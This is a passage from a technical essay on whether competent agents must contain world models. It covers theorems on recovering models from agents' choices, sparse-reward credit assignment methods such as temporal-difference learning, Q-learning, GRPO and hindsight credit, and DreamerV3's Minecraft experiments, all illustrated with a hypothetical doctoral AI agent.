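Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Instructions in ordinary language test few distinctions. Suppose an assay gives a usable result 35% of the time, a contaminated one 40% of the time and a blank one 25% of the time. If every instruction mentions only "usable" results, the agent must know the 35% to bet well, but its model could split the other 65% between contaminated and blank results in any way. The split would matter if contamination required a day of cleaning and the instruction included a date. So instructions with a coarse vocabulary require only a coarse model, unless the details they leave out affect something they mention.

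Vague words cause a further problem. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. *General agents contain world models* points out that its theorem covers the remaining case, recovering a model from a policy and a goal. That requires a definite goal, and "usable" may not be definite. Suppose the agent counts borderline results as usable, and 45% of runs qualify on that reading. In a bet on twenty runs, it will switch sides at 9 instead of 7, and the investigator will conclude that it puts the probability at 0.45. A second agent that reads the word strictly but mistakenly estimates 0.45 would make the same bets, so the investigator can't tell whether an agent has an inaccurate model or a looser definition of "usable".

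The difficulty is much worse for "write an original thesis", because people who agree about every fact can disagree about whether a thesis is original. The theorem still applies to narrow instructions that the agent understands as intended, and a capable agent probably handles a great many of those. The case for a world model in its policy depends much more on these instructions than on the sentence about the doctorate.

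### Random choices and simpler bets

Two of the original assumptions fit present agents badly: that the agent acts deterministically and that it sees the whole state of its environment. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and no agent sees the whole state of a university. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions while keeping the same kind of bet.

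For agents that choose at random, he needs a failure rate $\delta$ below one half, because such an agent can toss a coin to decide which side of a bet to take. One side must win, so the agent wins half of its bets whatever the odds are. Even the best possible agent can't win more than twice as often, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is never above 0.5, yet its choices reveal nothing about the odds. The deterministic agents of the original theorem can't hedge like this, so that theorem tolerates failure rates up to 1.

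Below one half, the error after bets on $n$ runs is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and fifty runs, this gives about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent on goals of the same depth. At $\delta = 0.4$ it rises to about 0.17. The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so randomness makes the recovered model less precise but doesn't remove the need for one. Cifuentes compares this to algorithms that use random choices to solve a problem with less understanding of it than a deterministic method would need.

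He also proves an error bound for goals with only two alternatives, like those in the easier procedure that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment. An agent therefore doesn't have to master the enormous goals of the original proof. An example is "get $r$ usable results in a row, or get $s$ unusable ones in a row". An optimal agent chooses the usable results when $P^r$ is greater than $(1-P)^s$, so the values of $r$ and $s$ at which it switches determine $P$. For deterministic agents with $\delta$ below one half, the error on these goals shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, at $n = 10{,}000$, $\log n / n$ is about 0.0009 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01.

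This improvement matters for goals stated in words because "either this or that" fits in a sentence, unlike a list of a million orderings. However, the long unbroken runs are still too rare to be a practical test of the agent's competence.

### Hidden states

The same bound for agents that choose at random holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks identical to it. Suppose the doctoral agent has the goal of getting at most 7 usable results from twenty runs of an assay that it can neither see nor hear. Given unlimited time, it can act at random and will eventually have run the assay twenty times without noticing. Its only real decision is still the opening one between "at most 7" and "more than 7", and it has to know the odds to make that decision well.

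Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that it arises because his goals refer to the true state of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that observes nothing could be optimal without knowing anything. He leaves open which transition probabilities an investigator could recover in that case.

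The choice between these two kinds of goal matters for a doctorate. "Establish whether the drug works" refers to the true state of the world, while "receive a letter confirming the degree" refers to an observation. Only the letter can serve as feedback, because the examiners can't see the true state either. Training on that feedback pushes an agent to predict examiners' letters, and the agent needs to know whether the drug works only as far as the truth affects the letters.

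Nayebi's treatment of partial observation fits this situation better. He replaces goals about states with tests, each made up of a fixed series of actions and a set of observations that may follow. The agent bets on whether one of those observations will occur. Low regret on these bets requires the agent to remember past events that change the odds. For example, two histories might end in the same polite email from the supervisor, but in one of them she complained about the method six months ago. If she will accept the next draft with probability 0.9 in one case and 0.2 in the other, an agent that bets well on her answer must have kept some trace of the complaint. It needn't know why she complained. We can't infer the transition function from low regret, because different hidden workings can produce identical observations.

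Such an agent can predict what it will observe after its actions without having a correct account of what produces those observations. This ability would probably be enough for most of a doctorate, but relying on it would be risky in the research itself, where the candidate is supposed to find out what produces the observations.

### Deadlines

Acting at random is optimal in Cifuentes's proof only because it doesn't matter how long the agent takes. He warns that the theorem might be false if taking longer carries a penalty, as it does in every real doctorate.

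The bet on twenty runs isolates the assay's odds because the agent is certain to complete the runs whichever side it takes. If each run takes a week and the grant ends in ten weeks, the agent can't win either side of the bet, so every opening action is equally good and its choice reveals nothing. If the grant ends in twenty-two weeks, whether the agent finishes depends on how quickly it can clean the bench and book the instrument. Its choice may then depend on its odds of finishing in time as well as on the assay's odds. The bet works roughly as before only when there is plenty of time to spare.

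A long task needn't be deep, but a deadline limits how deep a task can be. A weekly assay can be run about 208 times in four years, and if the agent could be sure of completing every run, the original bound for $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$ would be about 0.03. An annual review happens only four times, for which the same formula gives 0.24, and the final defence happens once. The theorem can therefore require an accurate model of routine laboratory work, but it hardly constrains what the agent believes about its examiners, who decide the outcome.

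The formula can also include a deadline. "Hold the degree within 44,160 steps" can be written as chains of "next, anything at all" that end in the degree, which gives the goal a nominal depth of 44,160. But it is still a single goal, so an investigator has nothing to compare.

The agent that wandered at random was optimal only because it had unlimited time. With one attempt and a fixed date, random choices would almost never earn the degree. Although a deadline weakens the proof that competent agents encode a model, it also makes competence without a model much less plausible.

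### Environments that can start again

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take another route to partially observed environments (POMDPs). They assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so the same history can be recreated and the agent tested repeatedly from the same position. Under that assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of the observations its environment produces.

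The reset can be approximate. A long history rarely repeats exactly, so Goyal and Yadav also accept histories that leave the agent with nearly the same beliefs about the hidden state. This adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

Games and software tests meet the condition easily, but a doctorate doesn't. Recreating the situation in March of the third year takes more than two years, and the supervisor will remember the first attempt. Any papers from that attempt will still be published, and their discoveries will no longer be new to the field. Even with a perfect reset, twenty attempts at a four-year programme would take eighty years.

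The closest substitute would be to enrol many copies of the agent at similar universities at the same time. Their situations probably would not be similar enough for the approximate version of the result to apply, since supervisors differ in ways that matter. Within the programme, the agent can repeat the assay, the data analysis and perhaps the drafting of a paragraph, so the assumption is reasonable for those tasks.

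### When the world changes

All these results assume that the odds stay fixed, but the odds will change over four years. *General agents contain world models* builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which studies agents that keep one goal while their circumstances change. The earlier paper proves that an agent able to cope with a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which describes what influences what as well as what tends to occur together.

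Suppose the agent has to decide whether to use or discard each sample. A lamp in the laboratory is on half the time. When it's on, 80% of the samples are spoiled, and when it's off, 10% are, so 45% are spoiled overall. As long as nobody touches the lamp, the agent should discard samples when it's on and use them when it's off. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp is a warning light that responds to spoiled samples or a heat lamp that spoils them.

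Then a technician rewires the lamp so that it's always on. If it was a warning light, it no longer means anything, and the rate of spoilage is still 45%, so the agent should use the samples. If it was a heat lamp, 80% of the samples are now spoiled, so the agent should discard them. The old records fit both explanations, so an agent that has learned only the correlation can't know which policy to follow.

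The proof recovers causes from an agent's choices much as the later proof recovers odds from its bets. Suppose the technician switches the lamp on with probability $q$, hides it from view, and tells the agent $q$. If it is a heat lamp, the chance that a sample is spoiled is $0.1 + 0.7q$, so an optimal agent switches from using samples to discarding them when $q$ passes 0.57. If it is a warning light, the chance is 0.45 whatever $q$ is, so the agent never switches. By trying many such changes, an investigator can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that influence the agent's success, including those the agent can't see. This works in all but a few finely balanced environments. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost.

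*General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent that knows the transition function can predict how often the lamp and the spoiled samples will occur together after each of its actions. That is enough to plan for any goal while the laboratory stays the same, but it generally doesn't show which of the two causes the other.

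This may be the most important result in the theory for the doctoral programme, because it needs only one goal. A table of actions was enough for one goal in a fixed university. If the university can change in many ways, the agent needs the right table for each change, and a full set of tables contains a causal model. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor's aim is the same, but to assess these patients without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

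The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a judgement about a sample. Submitting a chapter changes what the supervisor knows and expects, so most of the doctorate is formally outside the theorem. Richens and Everitt say this restriction mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, but they don't prove it. The theorem also assumes that the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, many more than would occur during four years at a university. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent facing fewer kinds of change would need a less complete causal model. Some changes also introduce things that weren't in the environment before, such as a new measuring technique in the third year, and these don't fit naturally into their framework.

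The theorem also assumes that the agent can't retrain after the change. It assumes the agent is told what has changed, which makes the task easier, so any knowledge necessary in that case is also necessary for an agent that has to notice the change itself. But a doctoral agent can often learn as it goes. Suppose it has found that drafts sent on Mondays get better comments, and it doesn't know that this is because the supervisor's group meets on Tuesdays. When the meeting moves to Thursday, the agent's rule stops working, but it can find a better day by varying when it sends drafts for a few weeks. If the department changes the standard for passing in the final year, the agent can't learn the new standard by trial and error, because it will meet the examiners only once.

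## What it costs to learn from one signal at the end

Trial and error can't teach an agent about examiners it meets only once. Even if the agent could restart the whole programme as often as it liked, each attempt would still end in a single pass or fail, and it could need anywhere from a dozen to more than a million attempts. That number depends less on the length of the task than on what the agent can observe along the way and how it chooses what to try.

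### The combination lock

A doctorate that depends on 20 two-way choices is like a combination lock that only one of 1,048,576 possible sequences opens. An agent that guesses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. An agent that keeps a list of its failures and never repeats one needs about half as many attempts on average.

An attempt either opens the lock or doesn't, so it yields at most one bit of information. Identifying one sequence among $2^{20}$ takes 20 bits, which would require 20 attempts even if each yielded a full bit. An attempt yields a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. The first attempt almost certainly fails, and the failure rules out only one sequence in about a million, so on average the attempt yields about 0.00002 bits.

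If the lock also has a light that goes out at the first wrong action, the agent can see which step went wrong in each failed attempt. Because there are only two actions, it then knows which one to take at that step next time. It can open the lock after at most 20 failures, and after 10 on average. The reward is as sparse as before, so an agent that ignores the light and keeps guessing still needs a million attempts.

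An explicit world model doesn't help with the dark lock. Until the lock first opens, nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the right sequence from the others it hasn't tried, so a model trained on that experience can't predict which one will work.

A doctorate is mostly like the lock with the light, because a student whose proposal is rejected finds out years before the defence. Some mistakes take longer to discover, such as choosing a question that another group is about to answer.

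### Temporal-difference learning

Once an agent has succeeded, it could credit every step with the final result, which researchers call the Monte Carlo method. The alternative, adjusting each value estimate towards the one that follows it, is called temporal-difference learning:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is positive when the agent's prospects look better than they did one step earlier.

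For example, a doctorate might have three situations before the pass: admitted, proposal accepted, and results in hand. All the estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a pass is worth 1. If the agent passes four times in a row, its estimates change as follows.

| After attempt | Admitted | Proposal accepted | Results in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
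| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

The first attempt changes only the last situation's estimate, because the other two situations each led to one still valued at zero. On the second attempt, having a proposal accepted leads to a situation valued at 0.5, so the estimate for having a proposal accepted moves halfway from zero to 0.5, which is 0.25.

Suppose the agent fails its fifth defence. Earlier in that attempt, when its proposal was accepted, the error was 0.6875 − 0.3125 = 0.375, which had already reinforced whatever the agent did to get it accepted. The failure halves the estimate for "results in hand" to about 0.47, but the earlier estimates fall only on later attempts.

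In this simple form, each attempt carries information about a success back by only one situation, so in a chain of 44,160 steps the estimate for the first situation would not change until the 44,160th attempt. Standard variants carry it back over many steps at once, but the link between an early choice and the result is still hard to detect. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, predicts that both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods will become less effective as that link becomes more indirect.

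Until the first pass, every error is zero and no estimate moves at all.

### Sutton on the ten-year start-up

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel described a founder whose start-up pays out once, after ten years. People cope with such sparse rewards by giving themselves intermediate ones, and Patel asked how an AI system might do the same. Sutton replied that temporal-difference learning already does this. A chess player wants to win the game but can learn from capturing a piece, because the capture raises the player's prediction of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. Progress likewise raises the founder's expectation of the payout, which rewards the steps that led to it.

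Patel then asked whether this process could carry enough information, since someone new to a job has to learn what the clients like, how the company works and much else. Sutton agreed that the reward is too small to teach all of it, and described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that builds the agent's sense of its current situation, and a transition model.

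The transition model is an explicit world model. Sutton said that it is "not learned from reward". The agent learns it from everything it observes after acting, and reward is a small but crucial part of what the model has to predict. So in his answer, the value function deals with the delay before the reward, and the transition model deals with the amount there is to learn.

This is a design for an agent that nobody has fully built. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton claimed that the field had no instances of learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. Javed, his former student and co-founder, limited the claim to models that use abstractions the agent discovered itself. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since some game-playing agents plan with learned models.

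### Where the first correct estimate comes from

Sutton's chess player has learned from many finished games that capturing a piece is a good sign, but a first-time founder has never had a payout to learn from. If the founder's value function had learned only from reward, landing the first big customer would produce a prediction error of zero and reinforce nothing. The founder's growing confidence must therefore come from something other than past reward.

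One source is other people's experience. The temporal-difference rule works just as well on a record of someone else's start-up, so an agent could train its value function on records of thousands of completed start-ups before founding its own. Patel, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, made the related point that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small thing on top of trial and error. Learning from others is probably most of what makes a first attempt feasible for a founder or a doctoral student, though it may play only a small part in the life of a squirrel, Sutton's favourite example of intelligence.

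An agent could also practice on shorter goals. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that train only on nearby goals and get better at reaching distant ones. Similarly, a founder who has launched a few small products may recognize early progress. But this approach depends on generalizing well from one situation to another, and Sutton told Patel that the field has very few automated ways to produce such generalization.

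An agent can also calculate its estimates from a transition model. Suppose it has never finished a doctorate, but has learned that 70% of its proposals are accepted and 60% of accepted projects produce results. It has also read that 90% of candidates with results pass. Its chance of passing is then 0.378 on admission, 0.54 once its proposal is accepted, and 0.9 once it has results. When the proposal is accepted, the estimate rises by 0.162, and this rise can reinforce the agent's actions before it has seen a pass.

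The 90% came from reading, though. An agent that had learned only from its own unfinished attempts would have no data about the defence. So a model can leave the agent needing outside information about only the last few transitions, but the agent still has to get that information from somewhere. Text could supply much of it if language models can turn descriptions into reliable rewards or predictions, which is disputed.

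### Exploring without a model

An agent with no source of correct estimates can start with estimates that are deliberately too high. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, analysed a method that does this without a model. Q-learning estimates a value $Q(x,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $x$, separately for each step of the task. In their version every value starts at the highest possible total reward, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value. It then updates that value:

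$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha_t\,\big[\,r + V(x') + b_t\,\big].$$

This is the temporal-difference rule with a bonus, $b_t$, that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. The bonus raises the estimated values of rarely tried actions, which makes the agent more likely to choose them. If they bring no reward, their values fall and the agent tries others. The agent therefore explores systematically even though no part of it predicts what an action will do.

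The learning rate matters too. Jin and colleagues set it to $(H+1)/(H+t)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt and $t$ counts the tries of an action. For a 20-step task, the hundredth try still moves the action's value 17.5% of the way to the new estimate, compared with 1% if every try had equal weight. The agent needs to give early updates less weight because they rely on estimates for later steps that are still badly wrong. This is crucial to keeping the number of attempts needed from growing exponentially with $H$.

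Regret, the usual measure of learning efficiency, is how much less total reward an agent earns while learning than the best policy would. The table shows how regret grows with the number of states $S$, actions $A$ and total steps of experience $T$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Explicit model? | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best model-based methods | Yes | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ |
| Q-learning with the exploration bonus | No | $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ |
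| Q-learning with occasional random actions | No | At least the smaller of $T$ and $A^{H/2}$ |

No method can do better than the first row of the table. Leaving out the model raises the guaranteed regret by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, which is about 4.5 for a 20-step task, so the agent may need up to 20 times as many attempts to reach a given accuracy. That increase matters, but it is small next to the effect of exploring badly. Both kinds of Q-learning in the table lack a model, but only the one that explores at random has regret that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

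Jin and colleagues also cite earlier results for agents with a simulator that lets them try any action in any state. These agents don't need to explore, and model-free methods need almost as little data as the best model-based ones. This again suggests that much of the difficulty lies in reaching informative states.

The guarantees describe how the number of attempts needed grows with the size of the problem, and they can be very loose for small problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the simplest version of the theorem guarantees nothing about the 20-step lock with a light until the agent has made about 13 million attempts, by which time a guesser would probably have opened it. At 40 steps, the theorem requires about 410 million attempts, while guessing takes about 1.1 trillion. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the state. In the 20-step dark lock, the state would have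 to include every action so far. That would create about a million states, and the guarantee would be no better than guessing.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP*, extended the approach to tasks that continue indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less. Their bound on the experience needed grows with the seventh power of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. Doubling that horizon multiplies the bound by 128. This growth is polynomial, so the method is "efficient" in the technical sense, but the bound would still be very large for a task like a four-year project.

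### Long tasks in small worlds

A longer horizon may by itself require little extra experience. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the experience needed must grow at least as fast as some power of the horizon, even with a finite table of states and actions. Wang (2020) disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, as it does for a pass-or-fail signal, the experience needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Going from 20 to 44,160 steps multiplies the horizon by 2,208 but its logarithm by only about 3.6.

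This is consistent with the lock example, because each step added to the lock adds a state, and the amount of experience needed to learn still grows with the number of states. Wang's result applies best to an agent that spends a long time in a small environment, such as a laboratory with 20 possible states, where it keeps returning to ones it has already seen.

A university has far too many states for that. The result also counts only the number of attempts, not the four years each attempt at a doctorate takes.

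### When a model saves exponentially many attempts

The comparison in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* covers environments small enough to list in a table. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, found a much larger gap in environments where observations are too rich for the agent to list each one separately.

The lock could have a lamp for each of the 20 actions instead of one light. After the last step, each lamp lights up if its action was right, and the lock opens if all 20 are lit. An agent that knows how the lamps work can read them after its first attempt, correct its mistakes and open the lock on its second.

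Under the definition Sun and colleagues use, a model-free algorithm can't read the lamps, because it has access only to the scores that a set of candidate value functions or policies give each observation. After a failed attempt ends, no more reward can come, so every candidate value function gives every pattern of lamps a score of zero. The algorithm can't tell 19 correct actions from none, so it is back to guessing among a million sequences.

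Their theorem concerns a family of up to $2^H$ environments that share a reward function. A model-based algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in any of them after a number of attempts that grows polynomially with $H$. If a model-free algorithm's number of attempts grows more slowly than $2^H$, then in at least one of the environments it has at least a one-in-three chance of ending up with a policy that falls short of the best by more than half the maximum reward.

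However, the model-based algorithm starts with a set of candidate models, one of which is exactly right. In the environments that Sun and colleagues construct, it also starts with information about which parts of the state affect which others. If there are 20 variables with four possible values each, and each depends on just one other, a model for a 20-step task with two actions has 12,800 numbers to learn. If each variable could depend on all the others, there would be about 3.5 quadrillion. Much of the algorithm's advantage therefore comes from having the structure in advance. The doctoral agent might get some of this knowledge from a handbook (for example, that the library's opening hours don't affect the assay), but no one will give it a set of candidate models that includes an exactly correct model of its university.

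The definition of "model-free" is also narrower than ordinary usage. A typical model-free agent has a neural network that receives the observation directly, so it can use the lamps. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a richer set of value functions can reveal the state and avoid the need for exponentially many samples. In small tabular environments the definition excludes nothing, so the theorem is compatible with the result for Q-learning.

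The lesson is close to Sutton's point about learning from all the data. An engineer could train a model-free agent's network to predict the lamps as a side task, but the agent would then have at least part of a world model.

### Language models that learn only from the final answer

Engineers often train language models with a single signal at the end. The model writes a long solution or works through a task, and a checker gives it 1 for success or 0 for failure. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, every action in those two gets a credit of about 1.73, and every action in the other six gets about −0.58. If all eight fail, their scores are identical, so the model learns nothing from them.

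Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculated how this method scales with the number of sub-problems in a task, $n$. They assume that the model solves each sub-problem with probability $p$, independently, once it has solved whatever that sub-problem depends on. The signal-to-noise ratio of the training update, meaning the size of the average update relative to its random variation, is then proportional to $p^{n/2}$. Averaging over $N$ attempts multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{N}$, so the number of attempts needed for a given ratio grows as $1/p^n$.

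With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 20$, that comes to 1,048,576 attempts, as for the lock. With $p = 0.9$, 20 sub-problems need about 8 attempts, and 100 need about 38,000. The growth is exponential in both cases, but a model that starts out fairly competent can handle much longer tasks before the number of attempts becomes impractical. Training on human text gives language models a lot of that competence before reinforcement learning begins.

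The theorem holds only under its assumptions, and $p$ should rise as the model learns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* warns that the variance of these updates doesn't grow with the horizon by the same factor in every case, because it also depends on how the actions' contributions are correlated and what the method compares each result with. The survey also describes an "echo trap" in an earlier experiment, where agents with sparse feedback settled into safe, repetitive behaviour. It treats this as evidence of one way training can fail, not as a general law.

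Fu and colleagues propose rewarding partial progress. They divide a reference solution into "reasoning points", such as lemmas or intermediate quantities, and reward each segment of the model's attempt for the new points it reaches. If the model reaches a later point by another route, it also gets credit for the points it skipped, so a correct answer always earns the full reward. They prove that this reward has the same best policies as a reward for the final answer alone, provided that some policy can reach the answer every time. The signal-to-noise ratio now improves with $\sqrt{n}$ when the sub-problems are independent, and stays roughly constant when each sub-problem depends on all the earlier ones.

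The method was tested on GSM-Infinite, a set of synthetic math problems that can be made longer by adding deductions between the given facts and the answer. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, after 400 million training tokens (short pieces of text).

| Reward during training | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
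| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points, with credit shared across the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, with credit for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Segment-level credit didn't help on the shortest problems but had a clear advantage on the longer ones. The reward for the final answer still mattered. All the versions with points also included it, and when Fu and colleagues removed it at length 24, the success rate fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the untrained model's.

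The method also made it possible to train on problems the model had failed in all 16 initial attempts. With a reward for the final answer only, about 0.2% of the attempts during training were usable, compared with about 95% under progressive point matching. On more ordinary competition problems, the method's success rate was higher than GRPO's on the main test set (45.9% compared with 44.1%) but lower on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition (53.5% compared with 56.0%).

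The count of reasoning points serves as a value function here. Fu and colleagues used a second language model to count them, and chose its instructions by checking that the count rose with the first model's actual chance of finishing from that point. The estimate can therefore be informative before the agent has ever succeeded, but only because someone else has already solved the problem. Reference solutions exist for coursework and many routine analyses, but can't exist for an original thesis.

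### Credit in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, divide up the credit without a reference solution. After a successful attempt, they show the language model the outcome and measure how probable it now finds each action it took. In theory, an action's share of the credit depends on the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

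where $\pi$ is the policy and $h$ is the probability of the action given the known outcome. If learning of the success makes an action seem more likely, it probably contributed.

In practice, they replace the denominator with the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt, and keep the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If the average is 0.8, an action that scores 0.9 gets a ratio of 1.125, while one that scores 0.4 has its ratio raised from 0.5 to the minimum of 0.8. They then add this finer credit to the uniform credit from GRPO. The extra scoring takes about 8.3% of the training time.

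In Zhu's terms, $h$ is an inverse model, so the method relies on what the language model has already learned about causes and effects. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may assign credit less precisely because they reason less well.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another fairly small model, on two sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the hindsight method had a success rate of 91.4%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it had 73.8%, compared with 66.1%. A method with a learned value function achieved 80.4% and 68.7%. GiGPO, which assigns credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same states, achieved 90.8% and 72.8%. The differences between GiGPO and the hindsight method are well within the variation between training runs. Finer credit clearly helped on these tasks, but methods didn't need hindsight to provide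 it.

The tasks were also short, with a limit of 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. Even so, the language model sometimes gave too little credit to early preparation, such as walking to the right place before cleaning an object. Tan and colleagues fixed much of this by averaging each action's credit with that of the next action, which raised the success rate in ALFWorld to 96.9%. Averaging works when the preparation comes just before the action it makes possible, but it would do little for a choice of topic whose benefit comes 40,000 steps later.

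Hindsight also helps only after a successful attempt, because the finer credit is proportional to the final reward and is therefore zero throughout a failed one. A doctoral agent could use this method to learn more from its first success, but it would need some other source of knowledge to succeed that first time.

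## Experiments in games with and without an explicit world model

Researchers can restart a game thousands of times and give two agents the same task, so most comparisons of agents with and without an explicit world model use games. A common test for long tasks with rare rewards is finding a diamond in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. The player starts with nothing and has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes.

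### How Dreamer learns

The best-known agent for this task with an explicit world model is Dreamer. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third version, DreamerV3, which has three neural networks: a world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function).

The world model compresses each image from the game into a latent state, a list of numbers that should keep whatever matters about the present situation. It has three main steps:

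$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is a running memory, which the network updates from the previous step and the action $a_{t-1}$. The network uses only this memory to predict $\hat z_t$, its encoding of the next image. It then receives the image $x_t$ and computes the actual encoding $z_t$. Training brings the prediction closer to the encoding. The network also learns to predict the reward and whether the game will continue, and to redraw the image from the latent state, which stops it from discarding too much detail.

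The actor trains only inside the world model. Each imagined sequence starts from a moment in the agent's recorded experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and this repeats for about 15 steps. The critic then estimates the reward that would come after the last step. Temporal-difference learning works on these imagined steps much as it does on real ones.

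Fifteen steps is under a second of Minecraft, so the critic has to estimate all later reward. Its horizon is also limited, because Dreamer discounts future reward by a factor of 0.997 per step. A reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for about 5% of its value. A diamond 24,000 steps away counts for less than $10^{-31}$, so it has practically no influence on the agent's first actions.

When Dreamer plays the real game, it takes the action its actor chooses, without looking ahead. It still needs the encoder and the memory, but it no longer needs to predict future states and rewards. Dreamer therefore uses its explicit model to learn the policy but not to plan individual moves.

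### Diamonds without human data

In the Minecraft experiment, DreamerV3 got one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, from a log to a diamond. It also gained 0.01 points for each heart of health it regained and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost. An episode lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. Ten DreamerV3 agents each trained for 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play, and all ten found at least one diamond. Hafner and colleagues also trained three widely used model-free algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, on the same task. None of those agents found a diamond, although some made an iron pickaxe.

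The average scores are closer together. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), Dreamer averages 9.1 points per episode, IMPALA 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1. At the end of training, Dreamer found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that Dreamer takes around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, which is also about how long a full training run takes on one graphics processor.

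The points for intermediate items helped Dreamer a lot. With a discount of 0.997, an agent that got a point only for the diamond would have almost no incentive to chop down its first tree. The equivalent for a doctorate would be a point each for coursework, the qualifying exam, the proposal and so on, instead of a single pass at the end. The game was also easier than the one people play, because Dreamer could craft an item with a single command, blocks broke faster than usual, and Dreamer received a list of its possessions along with the image.

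Dreamer and the model-free agents had equal amounts of experience, but not equal amounts of computation. The *Nature* paper reports that PPO runs about ten times faster than Dreamer at one of Dreamer's usual settings, because Dreamer reuses its experience more often. So PPO might have played far more Minecraft in the same computing time. The result is good evidence that Dreamer needs less experience, which matters when experience is hard to collect, but it doesn't show how well PPO would do with ten times as much experience.

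Hafner and colleagues also tested which training signal makes the latent state useful. On 14 tasks, they compared the full agent with two altered versions. One learned to encode images without using errors in predicting rewards and values, and the other without using errors in reconstructing the images. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal.

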